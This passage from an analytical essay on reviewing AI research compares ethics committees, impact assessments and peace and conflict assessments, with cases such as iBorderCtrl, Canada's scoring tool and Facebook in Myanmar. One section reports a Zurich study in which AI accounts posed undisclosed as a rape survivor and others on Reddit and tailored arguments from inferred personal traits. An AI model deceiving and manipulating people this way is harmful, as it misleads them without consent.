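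It is unclear whether this would work on a much larger scale. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, David Magnus, one of the founders, said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. A national funder would need many more experts and could lose the informal conversations that many of the Stanford researchers liked.

### Reviews by funders and governments

The EU has run ethics checks on a larger scale through its research grants. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the procedure under the funding programme that ran from 2014 to 2020. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues and had to submit a longer explanation only if they declared an issue. Scientific reviewers then scored the proposals, and those in line for funding went through ethics checks. Staff could pre-screen proposals that raised no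 immediate issue. Two or more independent experts screened the others and could refer serious or complex cases for a fuller assessment.

China requires ethics review by law. Its 2023 measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), cover research on people and animals, as well as research that involves neither but could threaten health, the environment or public order. Organisations doing sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up a committee of at least seven members, some of them from outside the organisation. Two-thirds of the members present must approve a decision.

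In April 2026 ten Chinese government departments issued separate measures for AI ethics review, with immediate effect. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) has an unofficial translation of the final text. Researchers must apply to their organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the organisation has no suitable committee. They describe their algorithms, data, expected uses and risks, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. It must consider whether the project has social value and whether its aims contribute to human well-being. This comes closer to judging the direction of research than anything in the Common Rule. The committee also considers fairness, control, transparency, traceability and privacy.

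Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems able to influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A project can skip the second review if it already needs a government registration or licence that includes ethical requirements.

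| | US IRB | Stanford's ESR | EU grant checks (Horizon 2020) | China's AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers review** | Federally supported research on people | An application to a participating grant programme | A proposal in line for EU money | AI research or development with ethical risks |
| **Harm to society** | Usually outside the remit | The main concern | Some kinds, such as misuse | Within the remit |
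| **Who can stop a project** | The board | The funder, on the panel's advice | The funder | The committee |
| **Checks after approval** | Yearly for many riskier studies | Yearly, in the grant report | For some projects | Usually at least yearly, or every six months for the three listed kinds |

On paper, the Chinese system has the broadest remit of the four, but that doesn't make its committees independent. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the draft version as a check that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee with that task might treat a tool for suppressing protest as a benefit.

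It is also too early to tell how the committees will behave. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported a pilot in selected regions in May. By August the authorities were still organising cities to carry out reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that they were AI-generated. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used another AI model to infer the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location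 and politics from their past posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators only after finishing, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. In a draft paper, the team reported that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to change somebody's mind.

An ethics committee had reviewed the project a year earlier. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. This was good advice that a test of the model's persuasiveness would not have produced. But the advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without following it. By Bovens's test, the committee could ask questions and pass judgement,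 but could not impose consequences.

Follow-up also failed. The moderators said the researchers had planned arguments based on general values, then switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee. This change made the study considerably more intrusive. Participants in an Oxford workshop, described in *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025), suggested periodic reviews for a similar reason, since AI methods can change between a project's approval and its start. They still thought existing committees were a good basis for reviewing AI research, provided the committees could call on experts and respond quickly.

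When the moderators complained, the university replied that it had given the lead researcher a formal warning and would review such studies more strictly. It also defended the work as valuable and called the risks minimal. It is hard to be confident that the risks were minimal when some of the comments concerned sexual violence and nobody had asked the people reading them. The team dropped its plan to publish only after the moderators' announcement had caused a public outcry.

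None of the three pieces of advice that the university made public dealt with what others might do with the findings, though the committee may have discussed this. A propagandist could learn a lot from a study showing which kinds of AI argument work best on strangers. Handling consent better would not have removed this risk, because most of the people at risk from a propagandist would not be members of the forum.

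### iBorderCtrl

The EU gave about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Before their trip, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard over a webcam, and software would look for signs of lying in tiny facial movements. Guards at the border would then see a risk score. The partners ran trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

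In an early laboratory test with 32 people, the lie detector gave the right answer about three-quarters of the time. Even if it did as well on real travellers, it would not be much use at a border. If 100 out of 10,000 travellers were lying, it would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag 2,475 honest people, so only about 3% of the people it flagged would be liars. Many psychologists also doubt that facial movements reliably reveal lies.

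The project had an ethics adviser and produced reports on ethics and law, including one on the danger of stigmatising people. In 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, asked the Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant, for the project's documents. The agency withheld many of them to protect the partners' commercial interests, and he sued. The case, *Breyer v REA*, was about access to the documents, so the judges did not rule on whether the project was lawful or ethical.

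In December 2021 the EU's General Court gave Breyer a partial victory. The agency had to release more of the general discussion of law and ethics, but could withhold assessments of the specific technology. The judges recognised a public interest in democratic debate about such systems and their public funding, but thought the project's duty to publish its results served that interest well enough. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

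Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot fully tell what the reviewers missed. The reviewers may have asked whether the lie detector worked and accepted a poor answer, or they may have left that question to the scientific evaluators, who had scored the proposal before the ethics check began. This secrecy weakens the case for ethics review, since much of the value of human judgement depends on other people being able to criticise it.

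The reviewers could check that the volunteers had consented and that the partners handled their data properly, but a real traveller who needed to cross the border could not refuse as freely as a volunteer. The reviewers were not there to decide whether European border guards should question people with lie detectors, which was a political choice. The partners themselves said that some of the technology would need new legislation before anyone could use it. So the project could satisfy its ethics requirements as research even though most of the public's objections were to a use the review did not cover.

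### The unrest model before a committee

If the hypothetical unrest project used only public posts and the team never contacted anyone, a US university's IRB might decide that the project involved no human subjects or was exempt. The software company's own research would probably not need IRB review at all.

The ESR would consider the project only if the university team applied for a participating grant. Its panel would almost certainly ask about authoritarian governments. The panel raised a similar problem with a proposal to interpret satellite images and warned the researchers that just naming a possible misuse achieved little, but it let that project go ahead without asking for a reply. The unrest team might promise to sell only to responsible governments, but the software company might not consider itself bound by a promise in a professor's grant application.

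In China the project would need a review because of its possible effects on public order. It is less clear whether it would also need the second, expert review, since the model predicts protests rather than starting them. The committee would have to consider human well-being, but it might decide that preventing protests contributes to human well-being.

A good committee could still ask the team to combine posts into city-wide totals as it collects them and never store anyone's name, which would be difficult to change later. The model might forecast almost as well, and the partners would have no list of protest organisers for a ministry to demand. The ministry could still buy the forecasts and send police to the city.

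## The case for assessing effects on people and their rights

A police force that buys forecasts of unrest may use them on people who took no part in the research, and in ways that no tester tried. An impact assessment starts from that use. Supporters of these assessments argue that harm depends on who uses a system, on whom, and what the people affected can do when it goes wrong. Assessors cannot learn these things from the model alone, so they need to examine a particular use in its setting.

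If a model predicts which tenants will soon fall behind on their rent, a debt charity could use it to offer help early, and a landlord could use it to decide whose lease to end. The model might be equally accurate in both cases, but its effect on tenants depends heavily on who uses it and for what, and on whether tenants find out about the prediction in time to challenge it.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a use of AI by its purpose, the organisation deploying the system, the people subject to it, the technical capability and the sector. The charity's use and the landlord's use differ only in purpose and deploying organisation. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act likewise requires organisations to document impacts for a specific use, not for a dataset or a model.

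Ljungholm (2026) draws on two government systems that went wrong in this way. The Dutch government's SyRI linked records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 because the law behind it did too little to protect private life and outsiders could not check how the system worked. The UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and dropped the tool the same year after campaigners sued. Both systems used ordinary techniques, but the people they assessed could hardly see or contest the results. Ljungholm argues that such opacity makes the right to be heard an empty formality. Both systems ended only after a lawsuit, and an assessment before deployment might have raised the same objections sooner.

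### Environmental impact statements

Most impact assessments descend from the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a dam, it must prepare a detailed statement of the likely effects. Usually it publishes a draft, invites comments, responds to them in a final version and announces its decision. In the 1970s a court extended the duty to a research programme on breeder reactors.

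The agency must also compare alternatives. Regulations issued in 1978 called this comparison the heart of the statement and required agencies to include the option of taking no action. That option gives readers a baseline for judging the project's effects and makes the agency explain why the project is worth doing at all, which it could avoid if it only had to compare one dam with another.

The agency does not have to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), local groups challenged a permit for a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service had compared five levels of development, from none to a resort with 16 lifts. The Supreme Court held that the act requires agencies to follow a process but does not dictate what they decide. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the local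 herd of mule deer to disappear, as long as it had properly considered the loss first. It also had to discuss ways to reduce the harm but did not have to adopt a full plan to do so.

Leaving the decision open makes sense because weighing deer against skiing and jobs is a political judgement. An assessor can estimate how many deer would die, but somebody who answers to the public should decide whether that loss is acceptable. The drawback is that an agency can publish an accurate forecast of serious harm and go ahead anyway.

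Other fields have copied the idea. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the racial impact statements that some US states prepare for proposed criminal laws. Officials predict whether a bill would increase the prison population or affect minorities more heavily, but legislators can pass it regardless. Katyal says that environmental statements, by contrast, require action when the predicted effects are bad. Under *Robertson*, the federal act does not require this, though some state laws, including California's, require agencies to reduce harm where feasible.

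The federal system became weaker in April 2025, when the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, including the instruction to consider no action, and left agencies to write their own procedures. The duty now rests mainly on the act itself, which Congress amended in 2023. Agencies must still compare a reasonable range of alternatives, but for the no-action option the act mentions only "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing" the proposal. An agency could read this as requiring it to list the harms of doing nothing but not the benefits.

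In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The court held that the agency approving the line did not have to assess the extra drilling and refining it might lead to, since those were separate projects. It also told judges to defer more to agencies. Much like the Common Rule's instruction to ignore long-range effects, the ruling lets reviewers leave out what other people will later do with the result.

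### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada introduced a directive on automated decision systems in 2019. Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *Canada Trends and Developments*, call it one of the first binding rules on how a government uses such systems. The directive applies to federal departments, not companies. A bill for a general AI law lapsed before the 2025 election.

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to assess any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. These are decisions that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa. The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment, which means that the people who want the system also assess it.

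Staff fill in an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and again before the system goes into use. The department publishes the final result on a government website in English and French. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to mitigate it. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to a score of at most 77. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum (at least 62 points), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50% and Level III to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV.

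For example, a department might plan a system to help decide who receives a disability benefit. Its scores are 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 30 for impact and 23 for data. These add up to a raw score of 90, and the outcome then depends on a single mitigation point.

| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
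| **Raw score** | 90 | 90 |
| **Share of maximum mitigation** | 79% | 81% |
| **Deduction** | None | 13.5 |
| **Current score** | 90 | 76.5 |
| **Share of 169** | 53% | 45% |
| **Impact level** | III | II |
| **Outside review** | At least one expert | At least one expert |
| **Final decision on each claim** | A human must make it | The system may make it |
| **Approval to operate** | The department's deputy head | Nobody above the official in charge |

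The department might earn the extra point by promising a better audit trail. The system would still have the same purpose and affect the same claimants, but the department would no longer need to have a human decide each claim or get its most senior civil servant to approve the system. Any system with a raw score from 86 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II this way.

The deduction is partly justified, because a good appeals process makes a wrong refusal less harmful. It can lower a system by at most one level, and the safeguards that the directive then requires do not lower it further. But the scoring lets the department substitute an audit trail for a human decision, and a claimant might reasonably prefer the human decision.

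No score by itself blocks a system, but at Level IV the department needs at least two expert reviewers and the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that can refuse. The government amended the directive in June 2025. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the same approvers for Levels III and IV and the rule that a human must make the final decision at those levels.

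Systems with low scores face few requirements. One set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows a raw score of 30, on an older version of the scale, for a system that helps staff prioritise claims. That score put the system at Level I, where the rules at the time required no peer review and no notice to clients.

Departments also have to address alternatives. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes one question on whether the department considered processes without automation and another on what would happen if it did not deploy the system. The five specific answers to the second question are all losses, such as slower service or higher costs. Staff could choose "other" and write that fewer people would wrongly lose a benefit, but nothing on the form prompts them to. Like the American wording of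 2023, the form presents not acting mainly as a loss.

### The EU's fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The duty covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including selecting job applicants, deciding on benefits and some police work. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with a high-risk system is exempt. Ljungholm wants to extend the duty to all high-risk commercial uses.

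Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

This list fits well with the argument for assessing uses, since a deployer cannot complete most of it without knowing the setting. But it leaves out why the deployer needs the system and what would happen without it.

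The deployer sends the result to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Public authorities also put a summary in an EU database, although entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section. The deployer does not need the regulator's approval to begin, but if the system later turns out to endanger people's rights, the regulator can order changes or withdraw it under other parts of the Act.

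None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027.

The EU has required a related check since 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation that plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. It must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and explain how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing. The authority therefore has more power in advance than the regulator has under Article 27. Katyal reports criticism that organisations do not have to publish these assessments, show them to outside researchers or invite public comment.

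### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Two months later its AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

HUDERIA has four parts. First, assessors examine the context of the system's design and use, and make an initial judgement on whether AI suits the problem. Second, they work out who might be affected and how to involve those people. Third, they judge how serious each possible harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be reversed and how likely it is. Fourth, they plan how to avoid or reduce the harms and how people who are harmed will obtain a remedy. Assessors should start early in a project and repeat the process as the system or its setting changes.

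A shop that wrongly suspends a customer's account could restore it in a day, but a family that loses its home because of a wrong benefit decision may never get it back. Assessors using HUDERIA would rate the benefit error as worse even if it were rarer. They would also consider harm to democracy, which people could easily miss if they looked only at individual claimants or customers.

HUDERIA is optional. Countries that join the treaty must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, assess risks, but those countries can choose another method. They have more freedom over how to deal with other private companies. Assessors must document the risks, but the treaty does not set up a public register. A bad result would not by itself block a system, although governments must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

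HUDERIA comes closest of the three schemes to covering the question of whether to use AI at all, but it is the only one that no organisation is directly obliged to follow. Canadian departments and European deployers have firmer duties, but they mostly have to answer questions about how to run a system they already want.

### Katyal's Human Impact Statement

Katyal proposed a procedure that companies could adopt themselves, because neither Congress nor most US states seemed willing to regulate algorithms when she wrote. A company would first publicly commit to fairness and accountability, since she thinks the procedure can become an empty exercise without that commitment. It would also separate the people who build an algorithm from those who check whether it discriminates.

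The Human Impact Statement itself has six steps before a system goes into use. The company would:

1. identify the groups that the system might affect, by characteristics such as race, gender and sexual orientation
2. find out how errors and uncertainty would affect each group
3. study whether the decision would harm a particular group
4. look for reasonable alternatives that discriminate less, or for ways to reduce the harm
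5. describe each alternative in enough detail for reviewers to compare them
6. name the alternative it prefers and explain the choice.

A bank could apply this to a lending model that predicts which customers will default. It might find that the model wrongly rejects 12% of reliable borrowers in one ethnic group and 5% in another. Under the fourth step, the bank could try predicting something other than default, add records of rent payments, or process the data differently. This might narrow the gap to two percentage points, and reviewers could see how much accuracy the bank gave up. The people it no longer rejected would benefit.

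The alternatives in the sixth step are "algorithmic design choices". None of the six steps has the company consider not building the system, or leaving the decision to people. Katyal's fifth step closely follows a paragraph of the old environmental regulations, and the sixth resembles a later paragraph about naming a preferred option. She left out an instruction that came between those two paragraphs, which was to include the option of taking no action.

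The omission makes sense for a voluntary scheme, because few companies would adopt a procedure that regularly called for abandoning products. It also suits her subject, because a company can often reduce discrimination by redesigning the model. The omission makes less sense when people object to the model's purpose. For example, a model that identified gay people from photographs equally well in every ethnic group would do well on most of the six steps.

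Katyal acknowledges that a full statement may cost too much and take too long, and that a company's own interests may shape what it writes. She therefore also wants to protect whistleblowers, and points to the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives some legal immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who knew a statement was misleading could then tell someone outside the company.

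### Who decides what counts as an impact

The main criticism of all these schemes is that assessors choose which effects to count and seldom ask the people affected. A benefits office might measure how many days a decision takes and how often officers overturn it. Claimants might care more about having to prove their disability again or being afraid to report a change in their health. If nobody asks claimants, the assessment will omit these harms and still look complete.

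Canada's scoring shows how much a form's designers can decide in advance. Answers about data can add up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the section on impact, which covers rights, dignity, health and income. Staff who do not know an answer have to pick the lowest-scoring option, so in the risk sections not knowing can count as low risk. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department could skip it and still earn the 15% deduction, which requires only 62 points, because the other questions are worth 67.

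Companies have similar problems. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies. They found that workplaces rewarded speed and offered little support for thinking about societal impact, and that researchers disagreed about what the term meant. Deng and colleagues then designed an assessment template with these researchers and 16 specialists, and tested it with 15 interns. The template may well help researchers think more carefully, but they still have to decide what matters.

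Supporters of participatory assessment reply that this is a fault in how organisations run assessments, which they can correct by involving affected people from the start. HUDERIA has a whole stage for this. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) goes further with an interview-based audit method developed with non-governmental organisations. Auditors look at whether affected people had a meaningful influence on a project's design and management, and look for a public argument for why the project uses AI and why this works better than the alternatives. The demand for this argument is close to the question missing from Katyal's list. The audit happens once a system is in use, too late to prevent the first harms, but a regulator could ask for the same public argument in advance.

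Much of the difficulty ordinary people have in following technical assessments seems to come from how experts write them, which weakens one objection to public participation. Bogucka and colleagues asked 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed system, using either a full assessment report or a short card in plain language. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. But the study measured only how well people could argue their case, and they also need someone who is obliged to respond.

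Participation also requires deciding who speaks for the people affected. Canada's questionnaire lists clients or their representatives among eleven kinds of outside group that a department might consult, alongside industry and universities, so a department can consult widely without meeting a single claimant. Even well-chosen claimants may disagree with one another. The argument for participation is still fairly convincing as a way to find harms, because people who live with a system know things that its designers do not. Participation does less to stop a harmful system, since none of these schemes lets the people consulted refuse it.

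### Assessing one sale of the unrest model

An interior ministry has now made the hypothetical partners an offer for their forecasts. Unlike a safety tester, an assessor could ask which officials would see the forecasts, what they would be allowed to do with them, and whether residents could find out and complain. A city that sends mediators and a ministry that arrests organisers would get different assessments for the same model. The assessor should also compare both uses with having no forecasts, when the police would rely on local knowledge and public announcements of marches.

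Probably no one would have to make this assessment. Canada's directive would probably not apply, even to a Canadian federal buyer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests, and a forecast for a whole city is not a decision about a client. Article 27 of the AI Act would probably not apply either, because the policing uses on the Act's high-risk list mostly concern individuals, such as predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime.

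A good ethics committee would ask for city totals, which protect individuals but also help keep the finished system off the list of uses that require a rights assessment.

If the partners collected posts from people in Europe, the GDPR would probably require a data protection assessment, since posts about protests often reveal political opinions. That assessment would deal mainly with the people whose posts the team used, so somebody who joined the march but never posted would be easy to overlook.

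A HUDERIA assessment would fit best, because it covers democracy as well as individual rights, and freedom of assembly would be an obvious concern. But the ministry could decline to do one, and the treaty does not require governments to apply it to national security. Consulting the people affected would also be hard. Protest organisers have the most to lose, and in a repressive country they would be taking a risk by identifying themselves to the ministry to comment on its software.

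The partners could commission an assessment themselves and refuse to sell if the result was bad. But they would have to rely on the ministry's account of how it meant to use the forecasts, and after the sale the ministry could change its mind without telling them.

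## The case for assessing effects on peace and conflict

Suppose a company trains a model to find lorries in commercial satellite images, so that shipping firms can track their deliveries. The model is accurate, the images are legal to buy, and the firms are happy with it. Then a country uses the same model to find a hostile neighbour's missiles, which are carried on lorries. The neighbour's generals fear losing the missiles in a surprise attack, so they keep them ready to launch within minutes, and a false alarm could now start a war.

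Most reviewers would miss this danger. Testers would see a high score, an ethics committee would see no research subjects, and someone assessing the shipping firms' use of the system would think first of the drivers. Supporters of peace assessments want someone to ask how a project will change relations between groups that might fight, including groups that never use the system.

An accurate system can also help a government repress people. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to track down Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man protest on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression (Giovanardi, 2024, *AI for peace*). A more accurate system would have led the police to stop fewer innocent passengers, but it would also have helped them catch more protesters.

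### Bush's method for aid projects

Aid workers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A new well or school can create winners and losers where people already fight over land and jobs. In 1996 Kenneth Bush, writing for Canada's aid agency, proposed a peace and conflict impact assessment, which estimates whether a project makes violent conflict more or less likely. *A Measure of Peace* (Bush, 1998) sets out the method. *Peace and Conflict Impact Assessment of Swedish Development Cooperation with Sri Lanka* (Bush, 2001) applies it to Swedish aid and reprints the earlier paper.

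In an ordinary evaluation, assessors compare a project's results with its goals. Bush also looks for unintended effects. In his example, a school programme raises the number of pupils who pass a state exam. If most of those pupils come from one social group, other groups may conclude that the programme favours it, raising tension even though the programme met its target. Another programme might miss its exam target but still reduce tension because pupils from rival groups got to know each other.

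Before the project starts, assessors consider how the conflict could affect it. They check whether the site is on contested land, what stage the conflict has reached, who holds power locally and whether the community supports the work. They then consider how the project could affect the conflict in five areas: institutions, security, politics, the economy and relations between social groups. Where necessary, they compare other designs and add safeguards. Bush also has them consider taking no action, an option that Katyal's procedure for companies leaves out.

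Assessors keep monitoring during the project because a conflict can change quickly. Afterwards, they look mainly at whether life has improved for people in the conflict zone.

Bush's Swedish study compares two irrigation schemes in Sri Lanka that had opposite effects on the incentives for peace. The Mahaweli scheme settled mostly Sinhalese families in areas that many Tamils regarded as their homeland. At Gal Oya, farmers' groups shared water between Sinhalese farmers upstream and Tamil farmers downstream. An evaluator who measured only the irrigated land could have judged both schemes successful.

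Peace assessments could favour whoever is already in power, since most change causes some tension. Bush points out that successful development usually challenges the status quo, and that leaving an unjust system alone can also prolong violence. He therefore treats violence as the harm and accepts that people will disagree. An assessor paid by a nervous government might be less careful to distinguish disagreement from violence.

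The method also needs changes before anyone could use it for AI. Bush wants assessments only for projects in places at risk of violence, whatever their type. This works for a dam, which stays in one place, but customers can use an AI model in almost any country. It would probably make more sense to require an assessment for certain buyers, or when a service starts to gain users quickly in a country at risk.

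### Extra care in conflict zones

The "do no harm" approach grew out of humanitarian work in the same decade. CDA, an American organisation that studies aid, brought together charities, donors and policymakers to identify patterns in how aid and conflict affect each other. Aid workers who use the approach list what divides people in an area and what connects them, then check how each detail of a project affects both. An agency that hires all its drivers from one clan, or pays a militia for safe passage, may worsen a conflict even if it delivers all its food.

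The details can also promote peace. Bush describes merchants in Somalia who encouraged looting because drought and fighting had destroyed their regular supplies. Aid agencies began selling them food at stable prices to give them a reason to want law and order again.

The United Nations (UN) asks companies for something similar. Under its 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company should look for and address any harm it may do to people's rights. In conflict areas, UN experts call for "heightened" checks, in which the company also studies who is fighting, what they are fighting over, and how its own sales, hiring and payments could help one side. For example, a phone company that protects each customer's privacy should also plan for an order from the army to cut off one region. The principles are not legally binding, so a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring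 them unless national law imposes one.

### The legal review of new weapons

States have a firmer duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so a state should begin its review while engineers are still studying the idea, and few reviews of civilian AI start that early.

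Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit harm to civilians. They would reject a laser built to blind people permanently. They judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse.

These reviews also don't assess whether the weapon makes war more likely. A swarm of cheap, accurate drones might pass more easily than a crude bomb, because it could spare more civilians. But leaders who expect few casualties may be quicker to attack. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 comes closer. Before a member state approves an export of conventional arms, it must assess whether the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security.

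Each state reviews its own weapons under Article 36 and does not have to publish the results. Only a minority of states have a publicly known procedure. Software that picks military targets may well need this review, but an ordinary chatbot or a model that tracks lorries does not.

### What the SIPRI study found about civilian AI

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, examined this gap for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN's disarmament office. They drew on the views of more than 200 experts, many of whom they met in dialogues, roundtables and workshops between 2022 and 2025. They divide the risks into three kinds by cause:

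- **Misuse.** Somebody deliberately uses a system in a harmful way that its makers did not intend. The drone maker DJI opposes turning its products into weapons, yet fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.
- **Accident.** A system does harm that nobody intended, either because it fails or because it works and has side effects. Social media software that shows people what they like can deepen political divisions.
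- **Structural risk.** The spread of AI changes society or the balance of power in a dangerous way, even if no single system fails or falls into the wrong hands. Rapid job losses might cause unrest, or a country might arm itself because it fears a rival's lead in AI.

The satellite example involves both misuse and structural risk, because one country repurposes the model and the other responds to the change in the balance between them.

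Boulanin and colleagues think developers could prevent or reduce most of these risks if they routinely looked for possible harms and designed against them. This argument is convincing for misuse. Boston Dynamics, for instance, developed ways to detect when somebody has armed one of its robot dogs. The argument is less convincing for structural risk, because if 20 companies each add a little to unemployment or an arms race, each can truthfully report that its own product makes hardly any difference. They partly accept this point, since they call for governments to coordinate and set minimum standards.

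The researchers also asked experts to rate their concern about different misuses of AI from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave the highest rating to political uses such as surveillance, deception and persuasion, nine of 15 to cyberattacks, and one of 14 to physical attacks. The group was small and its members were invited, so the ratings are weak evidence of how likely these harms are. Still, the experts worried most about political misuse, and OpenAI leaves political persuasion out of its main safety framework.

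Small and medium-sized firms commonly said that dual use, the potential for a product to serve both harmless and harmful ends, was rarely a top priority. They had few people to work on it and asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. This is worrying because a small firm can build a specialised tool for drones or surveillance without employing anyone who knows about conflict. Large universities often have boards that could help, but researchers usually have to approach them, and junior researchers often do not.

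No country appears to require a peace and conflict assessment of civilian AI. Some aid agencies have used these assessments since the late 1990s. AI developers can follow voluntary guidance, including a 2025 UN handbook by the same three researchers. The largest developers publish safety tests, but usually nothing on whether a model working as intended could make a war more likely.

### Facebook in Myanmar

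In August 2017 Myanmar's army began attacks that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalist monks had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, where software chose which posts each person saw first. About 20 million of the country's 50 million people used the service, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

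Facebook then paid the consultancy BSR to assess its effects on human rights in the country. BSR did the work between May and September 2018, using a method based on the UN's Guiding Principles, and kept editorial control. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) covers actual and potential harms and recommends ways to reduce them. Facebook (2018) published the assessment that November and accepted that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its services to incite violence.

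A researcher could have asked much the same questions several years earlier. Bush had published his list in 1998, and the researcher could have answered part of it from the news.

| Bush's topic | Question for Facebook | The situation by early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Do groups there already fight? | Violence in Rakhine State in 2012 had displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya |
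| **Timing** | What else is changing? | Censorship had eased and phone prices had collapsed, so millions of people were going online for the first time |
| **Political context** | Who might exploit the service? | Nationalist monks were campaigning against Muslims, and most Rohingya had no citizenship |
| **Staff** | Can anyone read the posts? | Facebook had two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts, as Reuters later reported |

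Facebook also had a direct warning in July 2014, when a false rumour of a rape spread on the site and helped set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. Without predicting the attacks of 2017, it could have responded by hiring more Burmese speakers and agreeing with local groups on how to report dangerous rumours quickly. These steps would have been cheap for a company of its size, and useful even if the army had never attacked.

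Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's 2018 report "anodyne" and argued that it was quite different from the admission of guilt described in the press. In *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, a commentary introducing the report, Allison-Hope said BSR had based its recommendations on the view that Facebook could not deal with its effects in the country alone. This view is probably right, since Facebook controlled neither the army nor the citizenship law, but it is also convenient for the company, which paid for the assessment.

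### Tracing a conflict to one technology

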